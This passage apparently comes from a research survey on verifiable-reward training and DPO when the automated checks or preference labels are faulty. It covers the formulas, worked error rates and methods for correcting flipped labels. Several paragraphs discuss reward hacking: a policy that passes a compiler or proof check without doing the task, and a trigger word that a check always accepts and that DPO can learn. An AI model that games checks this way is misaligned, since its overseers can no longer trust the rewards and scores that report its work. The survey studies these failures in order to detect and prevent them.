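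The survey disagrees with an earlier one by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which says RLVR effectively ends reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Apart from compiler bugs, the premise is close to true, but the conclusion does not follow, because a policy can satisfy a deterministic check without doing the task. For example, Translation I does compile, and the check in the train experiment correctly reported that the labels matched. Gupta and Joshi still consider resistance to hacking a sound reason to prefer rules to judges, as DeepSeek-AI did.

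The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no studies that trained coding agents with faulty checks.

A higher benchmark score does not prove that a check was informative, either. In one study, rewards assigned at random raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have already seen the benchmark.

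Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report:

- the check's version and settings, and the share of outputs it can process;
- both error rates, or J, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, with a margin of uncertainty;
- separate experiments with false positives and false negatives, and attempts to fool any model used as a judge;
- the true reward beside the training reward, for the final and best versions of the policy and over several runs;
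- results for more than one family of models, including runs with random rewards and benchmarks newer than the models;
- whether anyone audited the reference answers, with the verdicts and code made public.

For the compiler-labelled pairs of Wu and colleagues, the most useful addition would be the compiler's false-positive rate on the sampled translations.

### From online rewards to fixed pairs

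These training experiments used RLVR, so the check scored the policy's outputs throughout training. When developers instead label preference pairs once and then train on them, the policy cannot try a new kind of output and discover that the check accepts it. Developers can also audit the whole dataset before training begins.

The Youden index still has a direct meaning for pairs. Take one correct and one wrong output for the same prompt, write $T$ and $F$ for the true- and false-positive rates, and assume the errors are independent. The check orders the pair correctly with probability $T(1-F)$ and inverts it with probability $(1-T)F$. The difference is

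$$T(1-F) - (1-T)F = T - F = J.$$

Correct labels therefore outnumber inverted ones exactly when J is positive. With the rates in the worked example, the check orders 73% of such pairs correctly, inverts 1%, and gives no label to the other 26% because it accepts or rejects both outputs. The compiler with a J of 0.15 orders 15% correctly and inverts none. The calculation leaves out pairs in which both outputs are correct or both are wrong, so a developer should also label a sample of finished pairs and count each type.

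Fixed pairs do not protect against systematic errors that are already common. Suppose 10% of outputs contain a trigger word that the check always accepts, and 20% of the rest are correct. The check accepts 28% of all outputs. More than a third of the accepted outputs contain the word, and none of the rejected ones do. In every pair where only one output has the word, that output is the preferred one, so DPO can learn to produce the word.

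Many developers repeat the process, sampling new outputs from the trained policy, labelling them and training again. This restores the feedback between policy and labels that RLVR has, but in larger steps. If the first round makes a trigger more common, the next round's pairs will contain more of it. A developer who trains this way should measure the check's errors again before each round and compare the results, because an error that was rare in the first round may have become common.

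In theory, training should not favour wrong answers that the check accepts over correct ones, because two outputs with equal rewards keep the same relative probability under the ideal policy behind DPO. Li and colleagues show that GRPO departs from this result because it trains the same parameters on every prompt. DPO does too, so it may also depart from the result in a similar way, but their experiments did not include it.

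### DPO with flipped labels

Research on noisy labels in DPO mostly concerns human preferences in conversation. Researchers swap the chosen and rejected outputs in a share of the pairs and measure the damage. If they know the share $\epsilon$, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon},$$

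where $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss on the pair and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the labels swapped.

In the numerical example used to introduce DPO, the loss was 0.30 with the right label and 1.34 with the labels swapped. If one label in ten is wrong, the corrected loss is 0.17 with the right label and 1.47 with the wrong one. The average over nine right labels and one wrong one is 0.30, which equals the loss without noise. The denominator approaches zero as $\epsilon$ approaches one half, where the labels carry no information.

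This correction uses the same flip rate for every pair, but real error rates are rarely uniform. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different rate in each direction. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the example. In its experiments, DPO and SimPO deteriorated fastest as flips became more common, and methods designed for noise deteriorated less.

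Newer methods try to identify the flipped pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training how likely each label is to be wrong. With 20% of the labels flipped, its average estimate was 47% for flipped pairs and 20% for the others. A random flipped pair received a higher estimate than a random unflipped one 73% of the time, so the estimates are useful but far from reliable. Extending the initial period before label correction from 7% to 30% of training raised the average score on three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6.

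The latest comparison, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), gives less weight to labels that seem unreliable. In simulations, ordinary DPO's relative error was 0.25 higher than the new method's when labels were flipped at random, and 0.14 higher when the flips depended on features of the outputs. The differences from *PLC-DPO* were only about 0.01. Using a good method for noisy labels therefore mattered much more than choosing among the best ones. The paper tuned every method on clean data, so its results still depended on having a set of trustworthy labels.

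These methods may work less well on the errors of a deterministic check. They can detect a wrong label when it conflicts with what the model has learned from other pairs. If a check always favours outputs with a certain feature, the other pairs contain the same error, so there is no conflict to detect. Gupta and Joshi mention related evidence from preference-based reinforcement learning. Errors tied to features seriously weakened a leading method for noisy labels in some settings, and a method with no correction often did better.

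Correcting flipped labels would achieve little for compiler labels. A compiler in the right environment inverts no labels, so $\epsilon$ is zero and the corrected loss equals the DPO loss. Swapping labels also does not help when both programs in a pair are wrong. A developer has to find these pairs by checking what the programs do, then remove them or give them less weight. Flip correction is better suited to labels from judges, or from tests that reject correct programs.
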